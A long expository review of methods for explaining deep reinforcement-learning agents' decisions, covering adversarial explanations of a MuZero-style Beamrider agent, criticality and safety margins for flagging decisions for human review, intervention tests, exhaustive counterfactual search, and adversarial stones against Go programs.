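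An agent needs both position and velocity to play MountainCar well. When a game contains more information than the agent needs, the training targets have a larger effect on what its latent states retain. *SkyNet* (2026) trained probes on the latent states of an agent that plans in a card game. A probe recovered the number of face-down cards fairly well, explaining 75% of the variation. But the ordinary agent had lost traces of hidden information that remained in a version trained with extra targets.

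Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, set out what a complete model would require. Let r(s) be the latent state for a true situation s, f the real effect of an action and f̂ the predicted effect. They call a model faithful if

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

for every situation and action, and if different situations always have different latent states. The equation means that predicting the next latent state gives the same result as taking the action and encoding what happens.

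Requiring different latent states conflicts with the purpose of SSAs, which is to reveal what an agent ignores. If brightness counts as part of the situation, an agent that ignores it is unfaithful by this definition. But for explaining a decision, a latent state can omit something irrelevant to reward without being defective.

Omitting velocity would be more serious. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of agent, not including MuZero, on simple control tasks. Probes recovered positions with errors of mostly 0% to 7% of a chance baseline. Velocity errors were 3% to 22% of the baseline, and were clearly larger when the agents learned from images. A single-frame SSA would hide this weakness, because a still picture cannot show the agent's estimate of an obstacle's speed.

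### Pictures of imagined futures

Woods and colleagues also propose using SSAs to draw the latent states that MuZero predicts when it plans. If the search rejected "left" because it predicted a low-value state three steps ahead, an SSA could draw that state, which might show the ship hitting the obstacle. This would give users something readable in a search tree made of latent states, but a predicted state may not correspond to any real screen.

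De Vries and colleagues followed the same sequence of moves in two ways, once by encoding every real observation and once by encoding only the first and letting the dynamics function predict the later latent states. The predicted states ended up in a completely different region from the encoded ones, because MuZero's loss doesn't keep them together. A generator trained on encoded states would therefore have to extrapolate to draw the predicted ones. EfficientZero adds a training target that pulls the two kinds of state together. The agent that Woods and colleagues trained includes this target, so the problem is probably smaller there.

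The prediction may also be wrong. *What model does MuZero learn?* compared the rewards MuZero's model predicted with the actual rewards, for agents trained on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout. The error grew with the number of steps, even when the agent followed its own policy and looked no further ahead than it had in training. The error was also larger for sequences of moves the agent rarely made. When the search explored without guidance from the policy, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The researchers caution that the results may not apply to agents with extra training targets.

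This makes it hard to answer "why not left?", because the answer depends on what would happen after a move the agent avoids. A low average prediction error would offer little reassurance either, because it does not show that a model correctly predicts the difference between two actions taken from the same situation (*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, 2026).

MuZero can nevertheless play well with an inaccurate model. Guei and colleagues decoded a search tree from Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row. The tree contained impossible positions, with stones placed on occupied points or added after the game had ended, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. In Go, the model overestimated some values and underestimated others, so averaging over many predicted states cancelled part of the error. Play in Breakout and Ms.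 Pacman still got worse once searches reached thousands of simulations.

The search averages over dozens of predicted states, so the move may be sound even when the picture of one state is wrong. Guei and colleagues' decoder drew impossible positions as a blur, which at least served as a warning. An SSA's generator learns to avoid blur because the discriminator would classify it as fake, so it may draw a sharp, convincing screen from a latent state that makes no sense.

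Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that newer agents can also play well while predicting poorly. They tested TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model, on swinging up a pole on a cart and balancing it. A version that received images and the true velocities earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 of a version that received the full physical state. But 30 steps ahead, its predicted latent states explained only 5% of the variation in the states it later encoded from real observations, compared with 83% for the other version. The tasks were deliberately simple, and the researchers present the results as counterexamples, not as proof that all such models fail.

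A tool might also let users edit a predicted state, for instance to see what would happen if the obstacle were further away. *Recovered or Memorized?* (2026) tested such edits on a pendulum model by nudging its latent state and comparing the predicted response with a simulator's. Predicting no response at all would give an error of 1. The standard model's error averaged 1.61 after 10 steps and 2.09 after 25. The edits assumed a simple linear relation between latent state and physical state, so the model may have learned the right dynamics in a form the test could not detect.

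In a game, a program can check an imagined future by saving the game, playing "left" for three steps and showing the real screen next to the drawn one. It can also compare the real reward with the predicted one. Suppose the drawing shows a collision but the ship survives. If the agent did predict a collision, the drawing correctly explains why it went right, but the user should not conclude that going left was dangerous.

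## Case studies from Beamrider

Five beams run from the bottom of the Beamrider screen into the distance, crossed by horizontal lines that move as the ship travels forward. In Pixelated Arcade's description, the ship can move sideways but has to ride on one of the beams. According to the manual for Activision's *Beamrider*, the player must shoot 15 white saucers to clear a sector. The laser has no effect on some other objects, such as brown space debris, so the player usually has to dodge them.

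Woods and colleagues present four frames in which their agent chooses between left and right. They explain each frame with altered pictures that favour one action or the other, and with reconstructions, which are screens that the agent should map to the same latent state.

| Situation | Policy | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle comes from the left | Right 97% | 3.5 |
| An obstacle comes from the right | Left 99.9% | 6.9 |
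| No immediate threat | Left 52%, right 48% | 0.08 |
| An obstacle is off the gridlines | Left 98% | 3.9 |

The score gap, in scores before the softmax, is calculated here as if left and right shared all the probability.

### Four decisions about steering

When the obstacle comes from the left and the target action is "left", the obstacle vanishes from the altered picture. This matches the reason a human player would give, that going left is safe if there is nothing there to hit.

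A missing obstacle can explain only part of a strong preference for "left". With nothing to dodge, the agent has no obvious reason to go either way, and in the frame without a threat it is almost evenly split. If the altered picture raised "left" to 90%, something else in it would probably have contributed. One could test this by removing only the obstacle from the original frame and measuring how much the policy changes.

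The frame with the obstacle on the right is roughly the mirror image, and the agent's preference is reversed. The comparison is useful because both frames come from the game rather than from a program that generates them. But the score gap is about twice as large as when the obstacle is on the left. The obstacle may be closer, or the ship may be on a different beam. The manual advises staying near the centre to avoid getting boxed in, which would make a dodge towards the centre more attractive than one towards the edge. Mirroring each frame, along with the past frames and actions in the agent's input, would be a simple way to test whether the preference reverses with the same strength.

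The near-even split is what a competent player should show when there is no immediate threat, but it also makes this frame the easiest to misread. The score gap is about one-fortieth of that in the frame with the obstacle on the left, so almost any change to the picture could tip the decision. A change that makes the agent go right here is therefore weak evidence that the changed feature matters much. Comparing its effect with that of random changes of the same size would help.

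In the remaining frame, the obstacle is between beams, where the ship cannot go. Objects in Beamrider move between beams, and the manual recommends shooting saucers when they are slightly off a beam. A player has to judge which beam the obstacle will end up on. The agent prefers "left" with 98%, and this choice has to depend on where the obstacle is relative to the beams or on how it has been moving.

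The reconstructions also suggest that obstacles matter. For one of the frames, they preserve the obstacle and the two enemy ships, though the ships' role is harder to judge.

### Why would an agent look at the gridlines?

In two of the four cases, the explanations suggest that the agent relies on the positions of the gridlines. This is surprising because the lines cannot damage the ship, but changing them might still shift the policy for several reasons.

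The agent may use the lines to judge where the obstacle is. If it judges the obstacle's position relative to the beams, moving a beam to the right is much like moving the obstacle to the left. The horizontal lines could similarly help it judge distance. This would be a sensible way to play, and the explanation would have correctly shown that the agent relies on the lines.

An agent could also use the horizontal lines as a clock, since they move as the ship travels. According to the manual, enemies generally follow a pattern of motion, so their next move may be predictable from how far the pattern has run. An agent that relied on this timing would do well in the games it trained on but might fail if the timing changed.

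Alternatively, the agent may not use the lines in ordinary play. Because the gradient penalty was weak, the network may still react to changes that never occur in the game along these lines. The search for an altered picture would find these reactions because it looks for the smallest changes that shift the output.

One could distinguish these by changing only the lines in a few hundred frames, some with an obstacle nearby and some without. The lines have to change consistently across all 32 frames of the agent's input, or the agent may react to the inconsistency.

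| What the lines are to the agent | Beams shifted sideways | Horizontal lines moved to another position that occurs in play |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler | Same effect as moving the obstacle the other way | Same effect as moving the obstacle nearer or further away |
| A clock | Little effect | The policy changes even with no obstacle nearby |
| A leftover weakness | Erratic effect | Little effect |

Rerunning the tree search on each frame would also show whether the agent's actual move changes, or only the policy network's preference.

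Pong shows why it is useful to test what would change an agent's decision. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe agents that returned the ball well but had learned to estimate its height from the opponent's paddle. The two heights are closely correlated because the opponent follows the ball. Heat maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents seemed to be attending to the right things for the right reasons. Hiding the opponent or changing its behaviour made the agents play worse.

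Blüml and colleagues look for such shortcuts by editing the memory of the running game. In their "lazy enemy" version of Pong, they read the ball's horizontal speed from memory and, whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, overwrite the opponent's position with its previous value, so the opponent stands still. The emulator then draws a consistent screen by itself. They have built more than 224 variations of this kind, most of which make the game easier or leave it about as hard. Every type of agent they tested performed worse overall. People mostly coped. In a version of Freeway with all cars stopped, participants averaged 35.8 crossings, compared with 17.7 in the ordinary game.

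MuZero was not one of the main agents in those tests, so the results don't show that an agent that plans takes the same shortcuts. The list of games also leaves out Beamrider. Testing the gridlines this way would require either finding the memory cells that control them or redrawing the lines directly in the recorded frames.

### The sector number

In one case, the altered picture strengthens the agent's preference for "left" partly by changing the sector number in the status display. Woods and colleagues treat this as a discovery about the agent, and it may be one, but there could be a good reason for the number to affect the decision.

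An agent that reads the sector number could anticipate dangers that are not yet on the screen. The Atari 2600 manual lists yellow chirper ships from sector 4, green blockers from sector 6 and orange trackers from sector 12. Each hit also earns more points in later sectors.

It is less clear why this should favour one direction. More valuable saucers or more dangerous enemies would change the expected reward of going left and going right alike. The number could favour one direction only in combination with something else on the screen. For example, the same object might be likely to follow the ship in one sector but not in another, so dodging early would make sense only in the first.

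The preference could also be an accident of training. If debris in sector 3 happened to come mostly from the right in the agent's training games, the agent could have learned to favor moving left whenever the display shows a 3. This would have helped in those games but would be useless if the pattern did not continue.

Alternatively, the number may have no role in ordinary play. The search may have changed a few bright pixels in the digits into a shape that never appears in the game, and the network may have responded to that shape.

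Two experiments would separate these possibilities. The first would paste the digits of other sectors into all 32 input frames of many recorded situations, without changing the game. If real digits have no effect, the agent was probably reacting to the odd shape. If they do, the second experiment would change the actual sector in the game's memory, save the game, and play on from the same position with "left" and with "right". The sector number is a good reason to go left only if going left scores more in the sectors where the agent leans that way; otherwise the agent has picked up a habit.

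Changing only the game's memory would not show whether a different policy was a response to the dangers or to the display, because the change would probably affect both.

### Four frames out of thousands

Case studies can suggest hypotheses to test. From the gridlines and the sector number, Woods and colleagues came to suspect two specific things about the agent that nobody would otherwise have thought to test and that a developer could now check. A single well-checked case would also be enough to refute a claim that the agent never uses the status display.

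The four cases don't show how often the method produces a picture that people can understand. Even if Woods and colleagues had drawn the frames at random and every explanation had been clear, the true rate of clear explanations could be just under half, since a method with that rate would produce four in a row about 5% of the time. Researchers also usually choose case-study frames that illustrate something, which makes the rate harder to infer. Similarly, gridlines appearing in two of the four cases doesn't mean that they influence half of the agent's decisions.

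A larger random sample with fixed settings would help, particularly if readers recorded what they expected the agent to depend on before they saw the pictures. The example in which the obstacle vanishes is persuasive partly because it matches what people expect, but people would learn nothing from explanations that always matched their expectations.

The Beamrider pictures are easy to read because the game's objects are simple and their meaning is obvious. The examples from the military simulation are not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether they are as readable. Woods and colleagues ran no trials with people in either setting.

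### Deciding which decisions deserve attention

A game of Beamrider involves thousands of decisions, too many for a person to study altered pictures for each one. The proposed tool therefore estimates how much is at stake at each moment and flags for human review those where even a small mistake could have serious consequences.

The estimate comes from Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*. They define the true criticality of a moment as the reward an agent can be expected to lose if random actions replace its own for the next n steps:

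c(t, n) = E[R | the agent's policy] − E[R | n random actions from time t, then the policy]

R is the total discounted reward from time t onwards. In Pong, a random move hardly matters when the ball is far away, because the paddle has time to recover, but it can lose a point when the ball is about to arrive.

Suppose a Beamrider agent would earn 300 discounted points from now on, but only 240 on average if it first took four random actions. The true criticality for n = 4 is then 60. Trying every four-action sequence would be impractical, since 18 actions allow 104,976 of them. Grushin and colleagues instead save the game and play out random versions, at least ten, until the average loss is precise enough. They follow each version for 459 steps, after which a discount factor of 0.99 leaves rewards with less than 1% of their original weight.

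These simulations take too long to run while an agent is acting, and outside a game it may be impossible to go back and try again. So the tool also needs a proxy criticality, a number it can compute immediately from the agent's outputs. This is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values or, for agents that only produce a policy, between the highest and lowest log probabilities.

The near-even frame shows how the second version can mislead. If staying put was also an option, its probability must have been below about 1%, since left and right add up to 100%. The difference between the highest and lowest log probabilities would then be at least 3.9, even though nothing threatens the ship and it barely matters which way it goes. The agent strongly avoids one option, but the metric doesn't measure whether choosing it would do any harm.

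The safety margin deals with such errors statistically. It is the largest number of random actions the agent can take while its chance of losing more reward than the user tolerates stays at or below a set level, usually 5%. Because the user chooses the tolerated loss, the same moment can have a small margin for a cautious user and a large one for someone willing to risk more.

### How simulations become a lookup table

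Grushin and colleagues ran 1,000 games for each agent and picked one moment from each game. They chose half of the moments at random and the other half to cover the range of proxy criticality more evenly, because most moments in a game have a low proxy criticality. At each moment they recorded the proxy criticality and estimated the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions.

Next, they smoothed the results into a continuous distribution and found the 95th percentile of true criticality for each proxy value and number of actions. They also adjusted the curves so that a higher proxy value never gives a larger margin. The table then needs only the current proxy value and the tolerance to return the margin immediately.

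In one example from Woods and colleagues, the proxy criticality is 23.4. The margin is 4 if the user tolerates a loss of 220 points, and 16 if the user tolerates 440. On the range of 0 to 800 that they give for rewards, these losses are about a quarter and just over a half. The following invented percentiles would produce the same two margins:

| Random actions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
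| 95th percentile of the loss, in points | 60 | 110 | 190 | 260 | 410 | 600 |

Four random actions stay below 220 points but eight do not, and sixteen stay below 440 but thirty-two do not. If the table uses these same steps, a listed margin of 4 could be anything from 4 to 7, because nobody simulated 5, 6 or 7.

A user could learn little from the 23.4 alone, because it is the agent's estimate of what a single choice is worth. The table connects that estimate to losses that occurred in simulations. Using the table also protects the tool against some problems with robustness training. If training inflates all gaps between Q-values by the same factor, a table built for the retrained agent will correct for this. If training puts the rejected actions in the wrong order, the proxy becomes noisier. The 95th percentile then rises in moments that are actually safe, and the tool alerts the user more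 often than necessary.

To check the percentiles, Grushin and colleagues built the curves from 800 of the moments, excluding those with the highest proxy values, and tested them on the other 200. Across two agents and two games, the true criticality stayed below the curve in 93% to 100% of cases, against a target of 95%. The curves are less certain where the proxy is high, because those moments are rare. For Beamrider, the effective sample size there could be as low as 35 to 39, and the researchers conservatively estimate that the 95% figure could be 9 or 10 percentage points too high.

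A margin of 16 also doesn't mean that the agent can safely be wrong 16 times in a row, because the margin is measured with random actions, which are fairly mild mistakes. Some of them coincide with what the agent would have done, and a random move to the left often cancels a random move to the right. An agent that misjudges an obstacle may steer towards it at every step. Grushin and colleagues considered replacing the agent's action with the one it ranks lowest, but decided against it because an agent can be wrong about which action is worst. Korkmaz's results for robust agents support that decision.

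An Atari agent acts about 15 times a second, so a margin of 4 is roughly a quarter of a second and a margin of 16 about one second, which is too short for anyone to look at an altered picture and take over. For a game, the margins are mainly useful afterwards, for an analyst looking for the few moments worth studying. Live supervision is more plausible for decisions that take hours or days, which are the ones Woods and colleagues have in mind.

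### Would anyone have prevented the losses?

The most often cited figure on safety margins comes from Beamrider, where 47% of an agent's losses fell within the smallest 5% of its margins. Woods and colleagues write that these losses might be preventable. The abstract of *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that supervising 5% of decisions might prevent about half of an agent's errors.

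*Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023) tested A3C, which learns a policy, and APE-X, which learns Q-values. Neither agent plans ahead. Both averaged around 7,000 points, which the researchers consider an intermediate level. For each agent, they compared the proxy criticality in the step just before it lost its ship with the values from all steps of all games. The value before the loss was among the highest 5% in 47% of cases for A3C and 22% for APE-X.

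Chance alone would give 5%, so A3C's warning signal was about nine times as common just before a loss as it was overall, and APE-X's was more than four times as common. The signal therefore carries some information, but because the results differ between the two agents, we can't assume the 47% holds for a MuZero-style agent without measuring it again.

The experiment did not include any interventions. The agents played 100 games to the end, and the researchers looked at the values afterwards. Whether a person could have prevented the losses depends partly on how early the warning comes. The average safety margins before a loss were as follows, at a tolerance of 1.0:

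| Steps before the loss | APE-X | A3C |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.50 | 3.42 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.48 |
| Average over all steps | 4.72 | 9.20 |

(These tolerances are presumably in scaled-down training rewards, since the agents scored thousands of points.)

Four steps before the loss, A3C's margin is already well below average, while APE-X's is barely below average, and not below it at all at a tolerance of 0.5. An APE-X operator would get a warning only in the last two steps, a little more than a tenth of a second, when the ship may already be unable to avoid the collision.

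True criticality would not help much with these last moments either. If the agent is about to steer into an obstacle, random actions can hardly make things worse, so the true criticality is low. It could even be negative, because a random move might save the ship. Grushin and colleagues recognise this and rely on the proxy instead, which they expect to be high because the moment resembles others in which the agent has learned that a lot is at stake. They also left the last 32 steps of every game out of the data for the table, so the margins just before a loss come from earlier moments with a similar proxy value.

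The supervisor also has to know when to overrule the agent. In 100 games of 2,000 decisions each, with one loss per game, a supervisor who reviews 5% of the decisions will look at 10,000, and 47 of these will come directly before a loss. Some of the others will come a few steps earlier and may be just as useful. Most will be high-stakes decisions that the agent got right, because criticality measures how bad a mistake would be, not how likely the agent is to make one. Overruling even a small share of those correct decisions could lose more ships than it saves.

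Researchers could test prevention directly in an emulator without much difficulty. Whenever the alarm goes off, they could save and pause the game and let a person choose the next few actions, with or without an explanation. They could then let the agent play on and compare the results with those of the original game and of interventions at random moments. Pausing would remove reaction time as a factor, so the test would first show whether a better action was still available and whether people could find it.

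## Testing explanations by intervention and exhaustive search

Suppose an altered Beamrider frame persuades a user that the agent is steering away from an obstacle. If this is wrong, the user could find out only by testing a prediction that could fail, and researchers rarely make one. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three came with any further experiment. Others were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent playing Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

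### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey and colleagues rewrite each claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. They then change those objects in the game's internal state and let the game render the new screen. They do this in ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games that let researchers set the position of every object. Saliency methods mostly blur or mask pixels, which produces screens the game would never render.

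They tested three claims on agents that do not plan. One was the popular idea that agents in Breakout learn to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and aim the ball at it. The heat map highlights the tunnel, and if the agent recognises tunnels, the highlight should move with the tunnel when the wall shifts sideways. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern.

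Another claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers changed only the displayed score. They reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. The agent earned less, typically because it died early, but the score stayed about as salient as before. For one kind of heat map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. (Atrey and colleagues call all but one of these correlations insignificant, although three of the four p-values in their appendix are far below 0.05. They are weak in any case.)

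The heat map correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent. But it looked much the same whether the changed score did a lot of damage or very little, so it could not show how the agent used the score.

The last claim was that enemies in Amidar light up when they are close because the agent has learned to watch for nearby ones. Observation alone seemed to support this for heat maps made by blurring patches. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, saliency rose slightly as each of the five enemies came closer, and its correlation with distance ranged from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five correlations remained significant, at −0.13. The samples for the other four were smaller, so a weak effect could have gone undetected.

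Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but cannot explain it without other evidence. However, only their score experiment measured play directly. The Breakout and enemy tests measured whether the heat map changed, so the Breakout agent might still aim at a displaced tunnel. Checking this would require counting where the ball goes.

### The same test for an adversarial explanation

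Atrey and colleagues classify adversarial changes as distortions, which alter pixels without altering the state of the game or anything a person would notice in it. Adversarial explanations don't fit this category well, because the program alters only pixels but the user interprets the result as a different situation. In one Beamrider frame, Woods and colleagues had the program make the agent favour "right" even more strongly, which it did by adding light patches in front of the ship. They interpret these patches as additional obstacles, but that doesn't establish whether the agent also treats them as obstacles.

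One could test it on 200 recorded frames in which the agent is undecided between left and right (the numbers in this example are invented). The program alters each frame to favour "right". If it adds patches ahead of the ship and slightly to the left, along with faint changes elsewhere, the tester can then edit the game's memory to put a real obstacle where the patches were. The table gives the share of frames in which the agent would go right, for each thing it might be reacting to.

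| Version of the frame | It reacts to the "obstacle" | It reacts to the faint changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 50% |
| Altered picture | 95% | 95% |
| Altered picture with the patches erased | 52% | 90% |
| Real obstacle in place of the patches | 93% | 55% |
| Real obstacle on the other side | 8% | 48% |

The agent goes right in 95% of the altered pictures in both columns, so a user who sees only those pictures cannot tell the columns apart. The difference appears in the last three rows. It would also be worth testing a plain bright square in place of the obstacle. If the agent still goes right 93% of the time, it avoids anything bright, and the explanation has identified the right place but the wrong feature.

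The intervention can also change more than intended, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. A new obstacle might block the ship's line of fire, and the agent might go right to get a clear shot rather than to avoid a collision. The test should therefore use frames with nothing to shoot at. The obstacle also has to approach naturally through all 32 frames of the agent's input. Blüml and colleagues report that editing the memory adds negligible time, so the altered games would run about as fast as the originals.

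### Searching every nearby state

An intervention tests a change that somebody has thought of, but in a small enough game a program can try every change. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) describes a program that does this for a single decision. It returns the minimal counterfactuals, which are the nearest states in which the agent would act differently. It also returns the robustness region, a connected set of states around the actual one in which the agent would act the same. The region shows what could change without altering the action, while strategically similar autoencoders address a similar question about the latent state.

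The user first describes the state as a list of variables. The distance between two states is

d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| over the numerical variables + the number of categories that differ

Two states are neighbours if their distance is 1. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Put the actual state in a queue.
2. Take the next state from the queue and ask the agent what it would do there.
3. If the action is the same, add the state to the region and put any neighbours not yet seen in the queue.
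4. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and do not search beyond it.
5. When the queue is empty, pick out the counterfactuals closest to the actual state.

Although the search never continues past a counterfactual, it cannot miss the nearest one, provided the program can present the agent with every state along a shortest path to it. Suppose the nearest counterfactual is three steps away. The agent then takes the original action in every state one or two steps away, because otherwise one of those states would be a nearer counterfactual. So a shortest path to the nearest counterfactual stays inside the region until its last step, and the search will follow it.

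Elashkin and Grumberg's main example is Taxi, a game on a 5 by 5 grid in which a taxi has to collect a passenger at one of four landmarks and drive to another. The row, the column, the passenger's location and the destination give 500 states. They examined the same agent at different stages of training:

| Situation | Training | Action | States in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi is at the passenger's landmark | None | North, into a wall | 9 |
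| Same | Half | Pick up | 3 |
| Same | Full | Pick up | 3 |
| Taxi has to drive to the passenger | Half | North, the wrong way | 1 |
| Same | Full | South | 125 |

For the trained agent at the landmark, the three states differ only in the destination, which is irrelevant to picking up the passenger. Moving the taxi by one row, or the passenger to another landmark, makes the agent drive instead. These are good reasons for its decision, and the program confirmed that the agent follows them by checking its action in each state.

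The size of a region is harder to interpret. Elashkin and Grumberg regard the three-state region in Taxi as a sign of precision, but they regard a two-state region in MiniGrid, where an agent walks across an empty room to a goal, as a sign of brittleness. Distinguishing precision from brittleness requires knowing which action is right. An empty room often has several equally short routes, so an agent that switches between walking forward and turning may still reach the goal just as quickly.

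Which state counts as nearest also depends on how the user describes states, so a different description could produce a different explanation of the same decision. In Taxi, for example, moving the passenger to the far corner of the map is a change of 1, the same as moving the taxi by one square.

The main limit is scale. The program has to visit the whole region and its edge, though a faster version stops once it has found all the counterfactuals at the smallest distance. Even that version is far too slow for pixel inputs. A 96 by 96 greyscale frame has 9,216 pixels, so up to 170 million pictures lie within two brightness steps of it and about a trillion within three. Nobody could see the difference between any of these pictures and the original frame.

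Describing the screen by its objects makes the search far more manageable. A simplified Beamrider with 5 positions for the ship, 50 for an obstacle, 50 for each of two enemies, and 20 sectors would have 12.5 million states. If each call to the policy network takes a millisecond, trying them all would take about three and a half hours, or about a week with 50 search simulations per state. The faster version would usually need a tiny fraction of this. But someone would still have to write a program that draws 32 consistent frames for each state.

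### Exact answers as an answer key

Researchers have checked gradient searches against exact ones for classifiers. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a verification program that can prove that a change to an image is the smallest that alters the classifier's answer. The program could handle only tiny networks, so they tested a handwritten-digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. They measured each change by the largest difference in any pixel. When the proof finished in time, the smallest possible change was on average about 12% smaller than the one a standard gradient attack had found. In many cases the difference was 30% or 40%, because the attack had started in the wrong direction and stopped at a local minimum.

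An adversarial explanation doesn't need to be the smallest possible change, so being 12% too large would do no harm. A change in the wrong direction could matter much more, because the picture might then show the user a different feature from the one that would change the decision most easily. The gap was still about 12% for a network with adversarial training. Restarting the attack from random points near the original picture did not help much either, so a user could not rely on a few repeated runs to reveal the problem.

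For agents in a small game, STACHE could provide exact results against which to check adversarial explanations. One could train a MuZero-style agent on rendered Taxi screens with the gradient penalty, then make an adversarial explanation for each decision and compare it with STACHE's result. Suppose the agent picks up the passenger, and the adversarial explanation changes the colour of the destination to make the agent drive south instead. If the robustness region contains every possible destination, the real destination cannot be what made the agent pick up the passenger. The explanation would then mislead the user about the agent's reasons, even if the altered image does make the agent drive south.

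Such a disagreement could arise even when the gradient search had worked, because the search can reach pictures that correspond to no state of the game, and the agent may well react to them. STACHE searches only the states in the user's description. The comparison would therefore show how often a picture misleads someone who interprets it as a change in the game, as Woods and colleagues do with theirs.

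STACHE also has the advantage of needing only the agent's action, not a gradient, so it can test an agent that includes the tree search, as long as the search always returns the same action for the same state. Because Taxi is so simple, bad results there would be a serious warning about the explanations in Beamrider, though good results would not prove them right.

### What the usual scores leave out

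Most comparisons of counterfactual methods don't check the results against known correct answers. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four methods on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. The agent receives 38 numbers about five stations, such as bike counts and shortages, and decides how many bikes to move between stations. The researchers chose 100 states in which the best and worst actions differed a lot in value.

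GANterfactual-RL trains a generator to turn a state in which the agent takes one action into a state in which it takes another. The other three methods are versions of RACCER, which looks for states the agent could reach. RACCER-HTS searches a tree of future actions, RACCER-Advance explores the future with an evolutionary algorithm, and RACCER-Rewind uses the same algorithm to change past actions.

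| Measure | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER-HTS | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States explained | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Training beforehand | 50,000 s | None | None | None |
| Time per explanation | Under 0.001 s | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s |
| Proximity (higher is better) | 0.567 | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.560 |
| Share of features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Plausible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

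GANterfactual-RL is by far the fastest once trained, but nearly a fifth of the states it generates are impossible. For example, a station may hold more bikes than it has room for. RACCER-HTS changes the fewest features and takes the longest. The proximity scores are too close to favour any method. RACCER-Rewind produces the most varied explanations, though each method gives only one per state.

The 99% is less impressive because Gajcin and colleagues counted any change of action as a success, even if the agent would only move nine bikes instead of ten between the same two stations. Even RACCER-HTS changed 31% of the features, or about 12 of the 38, and none of the measures shows which of the 12 the agent reacted to. The comparison includes neither adversarial explanations nor tests with users.

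### When the action is a number

An agent that sets an insulin dose has no decision boundary in the usual sense, because almost any change to its input will shift the dose a little. Before looking for a counterfactual state, one would have to decide how large a shift counts as a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025) instead ask which slightly different doses would have led to a better outcome.

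They compare the actual sequence of actions a with an alternative a′ by adding up relative changes:

D = Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + δ)

Here δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Ignoring δ, raising a dose from 0.10 to 0.12 units adds 0.2, while raising one from 0.01 to 0.03 adds 2. The method trains a new policy that maximises G − λD, where G is the total reward and λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the original actions. It uses TD3, a standard training method for continuous actions, and subtracts λD at the end of each sequence. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that such sparse feedback may become a weakness in longer tasks.

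In one example, an hour of simulated diabetes treatment earned a reward of 12.8. An alternative at a distance of 1.13 earned 13.7 and followed the rule of giving 0.03 units whenever blood glucose was below 100 mg/dL.

Dong and colleagues tested three versions and also reran the original policy. The first version could change every action. In certain states, the second had to follow the original policy and the third had to follow a fixed rule. For Lunar Lander, where the agent controls a spacecraft's engines, the table shows the share of test sequences for which at least one of ten attempts earned more than the original.

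| Method | One gravity setting | Three gravity settings |
|---|---|---|
| Free to change every action | 81% | 82% |
| Original policy in some states | 65% | 54% |
| Fixed rule in some states | 31% | 42% |
| Original policy run again | 61% | 50% |

The free version did best, but simply rerunning the original policy found an improvement at least half the time. In the diabetes task, all three versions beat the rerun, and the fixed-rule version did slightly better than the others when there were several patients. A stricter measure is whether the gain in reward, relative to the rerun's gain, outweighs the extra distance. The free version led throughout on this measure, with 67% and 86% for diabetes and 38% and 94% for Lunar Lander. The test sets contained only 18 and 12 sequences, so small differences mean little.

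These explanations are easy to check by replaying the alternative doses in the simulator and seeing whether the reward goes up. But they come from a newly trained policy and don't show which inputs led the original agent to choose its doses. A doctor could learn that a lower dose at noon would have been better, but not why the agent chose the higher one.

### Meaningless stones in Go

The agents in these comparisons act without searching ahead. For an agent that does search, a test also has to show whether the decision still changes after the search. The best evidence comes from Go, where *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* measured how often one or two extra stones could mislead a program.

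Each stone had to be meaningless, which meant that it lay inside one player's territory and changed the chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points. The study measured this change with KataGo, the strongest of its four programs, using 800 simulations per position. An attack on the move succeeded if the target program switched from a good move to one that lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 points. An attack on the value succeeded if the program's estimate of its chance of winning was wrong by at least 50 points.

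Attacks with up to two stones succeeded against the networks alone in 92% to 97% of games for moves and 98% to 100% for values. The attack could try an average of about 600,000 altered positions per game and needed only one to work, so these figures don't mean that a typical meaningless stone confuses a Go program.

The researchers then attacked KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, varying the number of search simulations KataGo ran. Running one simulation is equivalent to using the network alone.

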